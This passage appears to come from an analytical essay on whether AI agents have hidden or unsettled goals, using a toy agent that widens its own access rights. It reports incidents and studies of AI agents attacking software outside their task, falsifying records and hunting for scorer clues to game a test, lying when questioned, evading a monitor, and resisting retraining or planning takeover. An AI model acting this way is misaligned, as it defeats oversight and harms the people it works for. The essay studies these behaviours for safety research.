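With a thousand copies, the average is again the same in both cases, at 400, but the engineer should expect very different months. The standard deviation measures how far the number typically falls from its average. If each copy's goal resolves separately, it is √(1,000 × 0.4 × 0.6), or about 15, so the number will lie between 370 and 430 about 95% of the time. If the copies share a hidden goal, the number will be either 0 or 1,000, so it can't equal the average.

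The two cases also differ in what the engineer can infer about other copies from watching one. If the copies share a hidden goal and one of them widens its access, G1 is ruled out. Her credences become 0.75 in G2 and 0.25 in G3, and she should expect every other copy to widen its access too. If the first copy leaves its rights alone, she should expect none to widen them. If the copies resolve separately and she already knows the chance, the first copy's choice gives her no information about the second. If she thinks the two cases equally likely, seeing one copy widen its access leaves them equally likely, because that had a probability of 0.4 in both. Her forecast that the next copy will do the same is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.

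A third possibility is that each copy resolves its goal once and keeps to the result. A copy that widened its access yesterday will then do so again today, while the forecast for an unobserved copy is still 0.4. If the engineers block and log every attempt for ten days, copies with a shared hidden goal will either all try every day or never try. If each copy resolves its goal afresh every morning, about 994 of the thousand will try at least once. If each keeps to its first resolution, about 400 will try every day and 600 never will. A copy that keeps to its first resolution may have a settled goal from that point on, because its later dispositions favour one candidate goal over the others.

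### Where a chance of 0.4 could come from

If the agent's final goal is indeterminate, each copy could still have a 0.4 chance of widening its access, but the indeterminacy doesn't imply that chance or any other. If the engineer knows only that G1, G2 and G3 are all admissible, she can say only that each copy may or may not widen its access, and that anywhere from 0 to 1,000 of the thousand copies could do so. Knowing that the agent follows Williams's rule Caprice doesn't help, since Caprice permits both acts.

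Some rules would let a forecaster predict a little more. *Rational Powers in Action III Instrumental Rationality and Indeterminate Ends* concerns ends that are indeterminate in a different sense, because they don't specify how much effort is enough or when to make it. Someone with such an end might prefer, at every moment, to keep listening to the radio rather than work toward it. On this account, she may turn the radio off at any of those moments despite that preference, and she must do so at some of them. If a forecaster knew that an agent reasoned this way, she could predict that it would do some of its work, but not on which days.

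The chance that a copy widens its access has to come from how the copies work, and the engineer can estimate it from trials. If 40 out of 100 test copies widen their access, her estimate is 0.4, with a standard error of about 0.05. Any error in the estimate shifts her forecast for every copy in the same direction, so an error of 0.05 shifts her forecast for a thousand copies by 50. Her forecast should therefore have a standard deviation of a little over 50, instead of the roughly 15 it would have if she knew the chance exactly.

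Separate copies may also resolve their goals the same way at the same time. Suppose the resolution depends on the wording of the day's instructions, and the company sends the same instructions to all its copies. On four days in ten, every copy widens its access, and on the other six, none does. On any one day, the copies behave just as they would if they shared a hidden goal. But the engineer can infer from one copy's behaviour only what the others will do that day, so her forecast for the next day is still 0.4.

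Even a weak correlation between copies greatly increases the spread in how many widen their access. Suppose that seeing one copy widen its access raises the forecast for another only from 0.4 to 0.46, which is a correlation of 0.1. The number that widen their access, out of a thousand copies, then has a standard deviation of about 156. Even with more copies, the share that widen their access will still typically miss its average by 15 percentage points or more. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) uses a similar model to predict that the risk from AI agents making the same mistakes persists however many agents there are. In its simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two less capable models from the same company, so buying agents from several suppliers may not make their choices independent. All the evidence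 comes from simulations, and it is an open question whether the result holds outside finance.

### Errors that a vote can prevent

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent AI models' errors are. They asked a fixed model each question at least thirty times and split its error into bias, which is how wrong its average answer is, and variance, which is how much its answers scatter around that average. They call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence".

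The cluster copies can be scored the same way, with 1 for a copy that widens its access and 0 for one that doesn't, which is what the engineers want. If the copies share G2 or G3, every copy scores 1 and all the error is bias. If they resolve separately, their average score is 0.4, so the squared bias is 0.16 and the variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The total error is then 0.40, and 60% of it is variance.

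The errors of the models that Hägele and colleagues tested became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or acted. One model, Claude Sonnet 4, gave a different response in nearly every sample when asked about being disconnected. Hägele and colleagues predict that future AI systems will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehaviour, but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This resembles the forecast for separate resolutions, but their results don't show that the models' goals were unsettled. When they trained networks on a single known objective, variance still came to dominate the errors as the networks grew larger, so an agent may have one goal and pursue it clumsily. They also worry that if developers train a model on the wrong objective, consistent errors will dominate as the model improves. A cluster agent that learned from a faulty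 grading program could be an example.

When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from the same model, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, and the bias didn't change. The engineers could use this by letting a copy change its rights only if four other copies facing the same choice would do the same. If the copies' goals resolve separately, all five agree to widen access only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). If they share a hidden goal, they always agree, and the probability of widening access stays at 0.4. Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is impractical for an agent acting in the world, because it usually can't undo an act and try again. A vote before a single important act avoids that problem, but a vote before every small step would make the agent very slow.

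### What inspection can find

In the earlier example, the lock takes the engineer five hours of work, and a breach would lose her twenty. At a forecast of 0.4, she expects to lose eight hours without the lock, so she installs it. If the agent has a hidden goal and she can discover it first, she needs the lock only if the goal is G2 or G3. She then spends an average of 0.4 × 5 = 2 hours on the lock instead of five, so an inspection is worth up to three hours of her time. Since every copy has the same goal, she has to inspect only one.

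If the goal is indeterminate, no inspection can reveal it, and looking for it may mislead her. Suppose she assumes there is a goal to find, reads "finish the assigned jobs" in the agent's file, and concludes that the goal is G1. She then leaves out the lock, and because the real chance is 0.4, she loses eight hours on average instead of five.

She can do better by looking for whatever resolves the goal. If she finds that phrases about grades in the day's instructions make the learned state prevail over the written sentence, she can remove those phrases. If a random draw resolves the goal when the model chooses its words, she can find out only how often each outcome occurs.

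*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) gives reason to distrust what an AI says when asked about its goals. It examines a July 2026 incident at the UK's AI Security Institute involving Anthropic's model Mythos 5 and an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack on software that other systems rely on). What Mythos 5 did during the task was inconsistent with what it said when the investigators questioned it separately. When they replicated the incident with several models, all except Claude Opus 5.5 kept attacking, even while saying, if explicitly asked, that this would harm a real person. If these models had hidden goals, questioning was a poor way to find them. If their goals were unsettled, those goals may resolve differently in a conversation than in a task, which would make the models' answers weak evidence of how they will act.

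### Training an agent whose goal is unsettled

An inspection in March may correctly find that the agent has no settled goal, but that finding may be out of date by June. Suppose the grading program develops a fault and starts giving full marks to empty files, and the company keeps training the agent. If the agent learns to submit empty files, it no longer fits G1, and G2 may become its settled goal. The engineer's forecast for the agent after training therefore depends on how well the grader works during that training, and she may know more about the grader than about the agent.

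Training can also settle a goal that nobody chose. Suppose the engineers dislike the copies' inconsistency and train the agent to repeat whatever the first copy did. The first copy had a 0.4 chance of widening its access, and if it did, all later copies will too. Before this training, about 400 of a thousand copies would have widened their access, give or take 15. Afterwards, either all or none will, as with a shared hidden goal, but the expected number is still 400.

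*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) warns of a related danger. The researchers tested whether methods that train a model to behave consistently strengthen or weaken faults it already has. They induced these faults on purpose, because with naturally occurring faults it is often unclear what the truth is. For example, they trained one model only on conversations in which the user gave a correct answer and the model confirmed it, then checked whether it would also confirm incorrect answers. Like the cluster agent's training, this training fits two descriptions, since the model could have learned either to confirm what is correct or to agree with the user. The study covers faults already present in a model, so it doesn't measure how often consistency training turns an unsettled goal into a bad one.

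### Whether the agent will resist a new goal

Bostrom expects capable agents to protect their final goals. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) explains why, using the example of a machine whose only goal is to maximise paperclip production. If something prompts it to consider caring about ecosystems instead, it judges each option by how many paperclips would result, and keeping its present goal leads to more.

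Suppose the engineers plan to retrain the cluster agent so that G1 is its only goal. An agent whose goal is G2 would expect 80 marks a month after retraining, instead of the 94 it could get by widening its access. An agent whose goal is G3 would expect 200 days of running instead of 365. Both have a reason to resist, but an agent whose goal is already G1 does not. If the goal is hidden, the probability of resistance is therefore 0.4, and an agent that resists today will resist again tomorrow.

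If all three goals are admissible, the agent has no settled goal to protect. It opposes the retraining when G2 or G3 guides it and welcomes it when G1 does. If it resolves its goal again each day and the engineers propose the retraining on three days, it will accept at least once with probability 1 − 0.4³, or about 0.94. If the agent instead has one fixed but hidden goal, the probability is still 0.6 after three proposals. The 0.94 figure assumes that the agent can't act on the first day to stop the engineers from asking again.

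The prediction that an agent will resist changes to its goal is weaker in this case but doesn't disappear. If the engineers wanted to retrain the agent to save electricity by switching off as many machines as possible, all three admissible goals would count against the retraining.

Even an agent with a settled goal may agree to give it up. In the paperclip example, a stronger AI might capture the machine and order it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems, and the machine could plausibly be persuaded to switch. The engineers could make a milder threat, to suspend the agent if it refuses retraining. Under G2, the choice is then between 40 marks after a suspension and 80 after retraining, and under G3 it is between 50 days and 200, so both goals favour accepting retraining.

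### Agents that settle their own goals

A capable agent may not leave its goal unsettled for long. Suppose it widens its access on days when G2 guides it and gives the extra rights back on days when G1 does, using machine time for each change. Each admissible goal would give the agent a reason to stop this waste, but in a different way. If the agent can alter its own file, it may make permanent whichever goal guides it on the day it notices the waste.

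*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace 2021) defends the more general idea that coherence arguments give a reason to expect advanced AI to be goal-directed, meaning that it consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Rohin Shah and others had argued against this. If there is such a force, it would tend to turn indeterminate goals into determinate ones. But it can act on the cluster agent only if the agent notices that its choices conflict and can change how it makes them, and it doesn't determine which goal the agent ends up with.

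An agent could also settle its goal by interpreting its own behaviour. It might read its logs, notice how many of its choices raised its marks, and write "I aim for high marks" in its file. That description may fit the logs no better than G1 does. But once the agent uses the sentence to make plans, G2 fits better than its rivals, as when Williams's Alpha makes up his mind that he is Omega. The agent then has a goal and the usual reasons to protect it.

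If the engineers expect copies to settle on goals and then guard them, they should use the forecast in which each copy keeps to its first resolution. With the same chances as before, about 600 of a thousand copies would come to guard G1, 300 G2 and 100 G3. Retraining the agent would be easy before the copies began guarding their goals and harder afterwards.

### The timing problem

The argument against goal preservation in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) applies even to agents with settled goals. The paper distinguishes means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The prediction that any intelligent agent will guard its goals relies on means-rationality alone. But according to the paper, abandoning a goal does not in itself mean failing to take a required means to any goal the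 agent has.

A critic of the paper illustrates the argument with Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows that she will lose this goal unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints on the first day but doesn't press the button. On the second day she no longer wants the wall blue, so she stops painting and never finishes it. If the paper is right, she is never means-irrational.

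The critic thinks Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall blue and pressing the button is a necessary means to that. The paper calls this the delay objection. It replies that Marian doesn't fail at her goal while she still has it, because the failure comes only after she has abandoned it. The critic answers that means-irrationality is not taking the necessary means to one's goal, whether or not one still has the goal when the failure occurs. The critic seems right if Marian wants a blue wall. The paper's reply is stronger if she only wants to avoid failing at whatever goals she has at the time.

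This difference affects what an agent will do, as a commenter showed in an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. Let V₁ and V₂ be the agent's goals in the first and second months, and let s₁ and s₂ be the states of the world in those months. One kind of agent maximises V₁(s₁) + V₁(s₂), judging the whole future by its present goal. Another maximises V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂), judging each month by the goal it has then.

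Suppose the cluster agent's goal is G2, and the retraining would take effect after one month. An agent of the first kind expects 94 + 94 = 188 marks if it refuses and 94 + 80 = 174 if it accepts, so it has a reason to refuse. An agent of the second kind would score the second month in finished jobs and might accept, but the commenter notes that it has a strange incentive to give itself a very easy goal immediately, if it can. An agent that looks only at the current month expects 94 marks either way, so it has no preference. Gallow's result that an agent with randomly drawn desires will tend to keep them assumes the first kind of agent.

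One of the paper's three authors accepted in the discussion that preserving a goal is usually instrumentally rational, and said that the argument isn't a prediction of what an agent will do. The claim is only that abandoning a goal isn't instrumentally irrational. The commenter expected developers to build AI systems that judge the future by their present goals, because people are roughly like that and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that aren't. The author found this plausible, but pointed out that it depends on future systems not being completely alien, whereas Bostrom's prediction was meant to hold for any likely superintelligence.

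The engineer can therefore still predict that an agent whose settled goal is G2 will resist retraining, if she has evidence that it judges what happens in future months by its present goal. She can get that evidence from how the agent handles other long-term plans. If its goal is indeterminate, she also needs to know whether the same goal will guide it long enough to make resisting worthwhile.

### Which case is more dangerous

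The danger in each case depends on what it takes to do serious harm. Suppose a thousand copies of an AI have an opportunity to widen their access every day.

| What it takes to cause serious harm | Shared hidden goal | Separate, resolved afresh each day | Separate, each copy keeps its first resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy widens its access once | 0.4 | Almost 1 | Almost 1 |
| At least 500 copies do so on the same day | 0.4 | Less than one in a billion | Less than one in a billion |
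| One copy carries out a ten-day plan | 0.4 | 0.1 | Almost 1 |

Separate resolution is more dangerous when a single success is enough, even if the chance is small. Suppose the engineer's figure is one in 10,000 instead of 0.4, and copies face the choice a million times. If the figure is her credence in a bad hidden goal, the odds are 9,999 to 1 against any breach. If it is the chance of a breach on each occasion, she should expect about a hundred. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) likewise warns that even a very small failure rate can produce many failures in a system people use millions of times. A thousand test runs would probably miss the problem, since they have only about a 10% chance of including a breach.

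A shared hidden goal is more dangerous when harm requires many copies to act together. If each copy independently has a 0.4 chance of joining in, 500 would almost never do so on the same day. But *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* also warns that rare failures can spread through replication or interaction. A copy with wider access might rewrite the others' instructions, or the others might adopt its goal, as agents did in the Hugging Face attack. If one breach would convert every other copy, the probability that all ten copies in a small company end up with wider access rises from 0.0001 to 0.994.

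The last row of the table depends on whether an agent carries its plans through. In an essay on when AI systems would seek power against their developers' wishes, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists "adequate execution coherence" among the conditions, meaning that the agent must later behave coherently enough to carry out its chosen plan instead of abandoning or undermining it for other priorities. Suppose taking over the company's systems needs ten days of work, and any day on which G1 guides the agent undoes all the progress. A copy that resolves afresh each morning has a 0.4¹⁰ chance, or about one in 9,500, of completing the plan in its first ten days, so there is roughly a 10% chance that at least one copy in a thousand does so. If the progress survives the days on which G1 guides the agent, the plan takes 25 days on average, and nearly every copy eventually completes it.

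Carlsmith distinguishes motivation control, which shapes what an AI system wants, from option control, which shapes what it can do. If the engineers discover a hidden goal, they can retrain every copy at once or decide not to use the agent. If all the copies hide the goal successfully, the engineers may get no warning before every copy acts. If each copy instead resolves its goal separately, with a 0.4 chance of a breach, the first few tests would reveal the problem, and requiring five copies to agree would stop most breaches. Neither testing nor requiring agreement helps much once each copy has settled on a goal and begun to guard it. A lock on the access controls, which is a form of option control, works the same way whichever goal guides the agent, so an engineer who can't tell which case she is in has the most reason to start there.

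## Finding out which case a language model is in

A vote among copies of the cluster agent prevents breaches only if the copies resolve their goals separately. Before the engineer relies on such a vote, she can put several copies in the same situation and count how many widen their access.

### Five copies of the cluster agent

Suppose she gives even odds to two hypotheses. Either the copies share a hidden goal, which favours wider access with probability 0.4, or nothing settles the goal and each copy resolves it separately, with a 0.4 chance of widening its access. She runs five copies and all five widen their access. The probability of this is 0.4 if they share a goal and 0.4⁵, or 0.0102, if they resolve separately. Her probability for a shared goal should therefore rise from 0.5 to

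0.4 / (0.4 + 0.0102) ≈ 0.975.

If all five copies leave their rights alone, the probability that they share a goal should rise only to about 0.885, because separate copies are more likely to agree on the more common act. If the copies act differently, they can't share a goal, provided each does exactly what its goal favours.

Real agents make mistakes, so this proviso is too strict. Suppose that copies with a shared goal act against it one time in twenty.

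| Copies out of five that widen their access | Probability of a shared goal if copies never slip | Probability of a shared goal if they slip one time in twenty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.885 | 0.857 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.320 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.037 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.039 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.515 |
| 5 | 0.975 | 0.968 |

A three-to-two split is still strong evidence against a shared goal. But if four copies widen their access and one doesn't, the engineer learns almost nothing, because that result is about as likely when the copies share a goal and one slips as when each copy's goal resolves separately. More copies would help, because thirty copies whose goals resolved separately would all do the same thing only about once in 4.5 million trials.

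Agreement can have other causes, though, and running more copies doesn't rule them out. The goal may be unsettled, but the day's instructions may lead every copy to resolve it the same way. The probability of five breaches is then 0.4 again. If the engineer starts with a probability of one third on each of the three hypotheses, five breaches leave her with 0.49 on a shared hidden goal, 0.49 on a shared cue in the instructions and 0.01 on separate resolution. To distinguish the first two, she has to reword the instructions from copy to copy without changing the task.

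Copies may also agree because of how the company runs them. A setting called temperature controls how strongly a language model's random draws favour the most likely word. At temperature zero the model always picks that word, so five copies with identical input will produce nearly identical output. The engineer then learns no more from five copies than from one.

Differences in behaviour between copies of a model can also be misleading. Two copies that both want high marks may still act differently if one has logs in which engineers noticed a tenth of intrusions and the other has logs in which they noticed half. So the copies need the same evidence as well as the same task.

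If all five copies widen their access, they probably don't have G1 as their goal. G2 and G3 both fit that result, though, and the shared goal could still be indeterminate between them. To test this further, the engineer can raise the chance of discovery to one in two, where leaving the rights alone is better under G2 but widening them is still better under G3.

### Twenty questions without an object

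In the game of twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) compares a chatbot to a player who never picks an object and only gives answers consistent with the earlier ones. If the guesser gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits the answers. If the guesser regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits, which could not happen if it had picked one at the start.

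They described the objects that still fit as being in "superposition", with each answer ruling some out. Williams's Alpha similarly rules out ways of settling who he is. Shanahan and colleagues extended the comparison from objects to characters. On their view, a chatbot keeps open a range of roles, each with its own beliefs and goals, and narrows the range as the conversation goes on. A role can have a definite goal, such as saving itself from shutdown, even when nothing settles which role the model is playing.

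They described what the regenerated answer would show but reported no trials, and the models they discussed had not been through the later training that companies use to give chatbots a stable character. That training might make one role so dominant that the others hardly matter. They also pointed out that a chatbot could write down its object in a monologue hidden from the user. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) turns their idea into a web game for students and likens it to a version of twenty questions described by the physicist John Archibald Wheeler, in which the questions create the object. The game doesn't measure how often models commit to an object.

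Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*. They told a model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it. In separate conversations, they then asked whether the number was 1, 2, and so on, with 200 trials for each. An honest player who picks a number before hearing the question would say yes to exactly one of the ten, so however she picks, the ten frequencies of "yes" should add up to about 1.

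For 11 of the 17 models tested, all from 2024 and 2025, the frequencies added up to 0.05 or less, meaning that these models answered no to almost every number. Huang and colleagues suggest that they were judging how likely any single guess was to be right, which is one in ten, instead of checking the guess against a number they had chosen. Models that reason at length before answering did little better as a group.

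Three models scored close to 1, but a model can do that without choosing a number if it happens to say yes at the right rates. One of them, an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, scored 1.085 with ten numbers, 2.18 with three and 0.08 with twenty. A model that had picked a number would have scored about 1 each time. GPT-4o said yes to 7 far more often than to any other number, in 60.5% of trials at a temperature of 1 and 89.5% at 0.1. Lowering the temperature therefore raises the chance of getting a yes to 7 in five conversations in a row from about 8% to 57%, without changing the model's weights.

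Huang and colleagues also tested models on a longer game, with up to 250 questions about a secret object, such as whether it is heavier than an elephant. A trial failed as soon as no object on their list fit all the answers. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 trials, after about 41 questions on average. GPT-4o completed 13.5% of its trials without a contradiction. The researchers attribute the failures mainly to the lack of a fixed hidden object. But when they told GPT-4o the object at every question and gave it the correct rankings by weight, size and so on, it still completed only 27.5%. Most of its contradictions therefore can't be evidence that it had failed to choose an object. Similarly, an agent with a settled goal may make conflicting choices because it loses track of its earlier ones.

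In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, the independent researcher Shkolnikov (2026) gives an argument that doesn't depend on such errors. Suppose someone tells a model to choose a number secretly and reply only "DONE". With fixed weights, the text so far determines the model's state. If the temperature is zero until the user asks for the number, every game is in the same state at that point. If the user then raises the temperature and gets 3 in one game, 7 in another and 9 in a third, the difference arose in the final reply. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for cases where an observer mistakes a later report of a choice for evidence that the model chose earlier. An observer can make the same mistake about reasons, because a model may make up an explanation after it has acted.

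Luo and colleagues interrupted a guessing game at various turns to ask the model for its secret. The answers drifted as the game went on, and they took this as a change in what the model believed. Shkolnikov replies that the question itself adds text and changes the model's state, so an answer shows only what the model favours once asked. He leaves open whether models can hold hidden choices, but evidence for one would have to come from the network's activity before the question.

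His argument also helps show where the engineer's two hypotheses differ. Copies of the cluster agent with the same weights and instructions start in the same state, so any hidden goal must already be in that state, and anything that makes the copies differ must come later, from random draws or from what each copy encounters. If the choice comes down to a single word and the engineer can read the network's scores for each possible word, she can see the 0.4 directly. For a longer task, she can rewind a copy to various points in its record and run it again many times from each. Suppose 40 in 100 runs from the start widen their access, but 98 in 100 do so when she restarts a copy from its tenth step. Then the goal that guided that copy was settled during its first ten steps.

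These games don't show that language models lack settled goals. Nothing in a model's training gives it a reason to prefer 6 to 4, but thousands of rounds of training may have made it favour finished jobs over unfinished ones. The games do show that a model told to settle on something privately often doesn't, and that its later answer is poor evidence of what, if anything, it settled on.

### Choices that shift with the conversation

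A settled goal constrains many choices at once. If the cluster agent prefers a finished job to ten extra marks, and ten extra marks to an extra day of running time, it should prefer the finished job to the extra day. If it prefers the extra day, no utility function fits all three choices. An engineer could ask the agent about hundreds of such pairs, fit a utility function to some of the answers and check how well it predicts the rest. She would have to ask in several wordings, since a function that fits one wording might describe only the agent's response to that wording.

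Consistency within one conversation may not last through a longer one. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes an experiment in which Geng and colleagues asked models about moral dilemmas and political questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, and then had them act, for example by choosing between single-use and reusable cutlery. Next, some models debated the question or tried to persuade one another, while others read documents or did research related to it. Afterwards, the models' stated beliefs had shifted significantly, and their choices had shifted with them.

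People change their minds after a debate too, so the shift doesn't show that the models had no settled view beforehand. A model may also have kept the same values and learned something about plastics. One could test whether its values were unsettled by giving many copies the same documents in different orders, or by padding the conversation with irrelevant text. If copies that have read the same things make opposite choices, new information isn't a good explanation. But the copies might still have a settled goal and pursue it badly, like the networks that Hägele and colleagues trained on one known objective.

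### Why observers cannot simply read off a goal

Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which we can often work out one from the other two. If a dog leaves a plate of sausages alone while its owner is in the room and eats them when he goes out, we can infer something about what it believes, because we are fairly sure that animals mostly want to feed, flee, fight and mate. Researchers are unsure of both the desires and the beliefs of language models, so they have only the actions as evidence.

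In ordinary conversation, even a model's actions are hard to identify. The best evidence that a person is lying is often that he acts against what he says. A chatbot that only writes text may contradict itself, but nothing shows which statement it meant. Smith and colleagues suggest that agents that write code or use tools may be easier to interpret. This would help the engineer, since widening access rights is an act with consequences.

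Behaviour that looks like planned deception may be a habit. Farquhar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy, which decided whether to lend. Training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities and penalised it for mentioning nationality in the summary. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It may have planned to get this past a monitor, or it may have picked up a habit of writing more harshly about some nationalities. Researchers could test which explanation is right by changing what the model has reason to think the monitor will notice and watching whether its language changes.

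A model may also be playing a role. In one test, the model plays a guard at a secret facility under the White House, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lied to him, but it also narrated its own posture and tone of voice as if it were writing a story. When the researchers told it to stop role-playing, it almost always went back to describing itself as Gemini. But when they used a prompt to tell it that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to make it drop the claim. They think this prompt may have changed what the model believed about itself. A test with five copies would miss the difference between role-playing and a changed belief, because all five would receive the same prompt and could agree while playing a role.

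One way to validate any such test is to train a model towards a particular goal or belief and see whether the test finds it. Smith and colleagues were at first very hopeful about this approach but came to doubt it. Training directly shapes what a model does, but to check whether the model has also acquired the intended belief or motive, researchers have to use the same methods they would use on any other model. For example, a cluster agent trained to seek marks might have marks as its goal, or it might only have learned the acts that earned them in training.

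### Starting from behaviour

Researchers who look for a goal inside a network usually begin with a state that might represent it, and then check whether that state does what a desire would do. Friedman and Duede argue that this order is wrong, because one can't tell which role an inner state plays without first knowing how the whole system behaves in many kinds of situations.

One of their examples contrasts believing a claim with accepting it. A defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent and plan the whole trial on that basis, while privately having no idea whether it is true. Belief and acceptance both influence what she does and fit with other things she thinks. But acceptance depends on what is at stake, so she might not lend the client her savings, whereas a belief should stay the same until new evidence arrives. A probe trained on true and false sentences detects a state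 that correlates with the label "true", but may not distinguish belief from acceptance. Similarly, the cluster agent's learned state that tracks expected marks could be what the agent wants, or a working assumption about what the engineers want that it would abandon if they said otherwise.

Another example concerns whether language models have intentions. When a model writes a rhyming couplet, researchers can find signs that it has picked the final word in advance, but an alternative rhyme goes on influencing what it writes. One philosopher took this as a sign that the model isn't committed to its choice as people with intentions are. Friedman and Duede answer that people also keep a plan B in mind and often carry out plan A in a way that keeps plan B open. If they are right, a trace of G2 inside an agent that acts on G1 doesn't by itself make its goal unsettled, though an engineer still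 needs to know when the agent would start acting on G2.

They take their model of good method from neuroscience. Some fish find things in the dark by producing a weak electric field. Researchers had studied how these fish respond to electrical signals applied to the whole body. They realised only by watching the fish catch prey that such signals come mainly from other fish, while prey produce narrow ones. This led them to a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

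For language models, Friedman and Duede propose varying the weights, standing instructions, prompts, available tools, and the length and content of the conversation so far. They also ask for "severe" tests, which a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail. The test with five copies is severe against the hypothesis that the copies resolved separately, since they would then all widen their access only 1% of the time. It is not severe against the hypothesis that they shared a cue, since they would then do so 40% of the time. Rewording the instructions makes the test severe against the shared cue as well.

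Behaviour doesn't settle everything either. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, the procedure in the player's head was a better guide to what she wanted than her call. Friedman and Duede want researchers to form hypotheses from observed behaviour and then test them inside the network. They accept that results from one kind of situation may not carry over to another, which is a serious limitation if a model can tell when someone is testing it.

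It is also easier to find evidence that a goal is settled than that it is indeterminate. An engineer has good reason to think a goal is settled if, for example, one description predicts the agent's choices in situations chosen to separate it from its rivals. She can't observe that nothing settles the goal, because the next situation or the next look inside the network might favour one description. She can become more confident that the goal is indeterminate only by ruling out the facts that might have settled it, and she needs a theory of what makes something a goal to know which facts those are. If she only wants forecasts, she can follow Friedman and Duede in setting aside whether the agent has desires at all, but she can't do so if her company has signed a contract about the agent's goals.

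### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of ExploitGym, a test run by OpenAI. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a string of text called a flag. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers.

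The investigators had about 1,300 records of individual agents, including their written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged on an improvised message board. These showed that the agents already had the answers, having worked out how the test generated its flags within hours of setting up the board. Many were also confident that their own tasks were impossible to complete in the intended way, so a stolen solution would have been little use to them. But they believed that the scorer would read their records and fail anyone who had obtained a flag by other means. They still needed a way to fool the scorer, and they hoped that records of other test runs on Hugging Face would contain clues.

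This belief was false. According to METR, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had. Someone who knew only this and what the agents did might have concluded that they didn't care about passing. Their written reasoning showed the false belief, which together with a desire to pass explains why they kept going. The investigators thus had two parts of the triad described by Smith and colleagues, who regard written reasoning as a sound but incomplete source of evidence about current models.

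There is some reason to trust the agents' written reasoning in this case. They worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but showed no interest in falsifying their reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to look at it. Whenever the investigators saw agents explain why they wanted to tamper with records, the aim was to trick the scorer, not people.

Learning how a scorer works is an instrumental goal, however. An agent may have pursued it to pass its own task, to help the other agents, or to do what the messages on the board asked. METR reports that agents joined the attack, despite recognising that it was unethical and outside their task, because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating and were generally inclined to help their peers. Some ran experiments that risked ruining their own chances so that others could learn from the result. That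 looks like a desire to help, but recruiters picked agents that had little of their budget left, and told at least one that it had no score to lose because it had already seen its flag in a way that it thought would disqualify it. Such an agent might have wanted to pass and turned to helping only when it thought it couldn't pass. One researcher also noted that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents in certain cases, so they may have treated requests on the board as instructions. METR did not investigate this, which was outside the agreed scope.

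The agents' agreement is weaker evidence of a shared disposition than its scale suggests. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. This would be a much larger version of the test with five copies if the agents had chosen independently, but they were reading one another's messages, and about 95% of those in the attack were copies of a single research model. The sample was also selective, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and the investigators studied only the 1,200 or so that used the board. Many of these had found the board because they had an impossible task and were already looking for a way to cheat. That search began before they had any contact with the others, so it is better evidence of a shared disposition than the attack, but it doesn't show how many agents with impossible tasks never tried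 to cheat.

The investigators could not read all the records themselves, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, do much of the analysis. The copies made errors that the investigators took some time to notice, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record they were reading, which may have made the agent's motives look better than they were. Other copies of the same model had taken part in the attack.

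METR did not assess whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI had withdrawn the main model, so METR could not run new copies in altered versions of the test. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, probably because something outside the test shut them down, and nobody knows what they would have submitted. In a rerun, researchers could tell the agents truthfully that the scorer checks only the flag. Agents that wanted only to pass should then submit their flags and stop, while agents that wanted to help the others would have a reason to tell them first.
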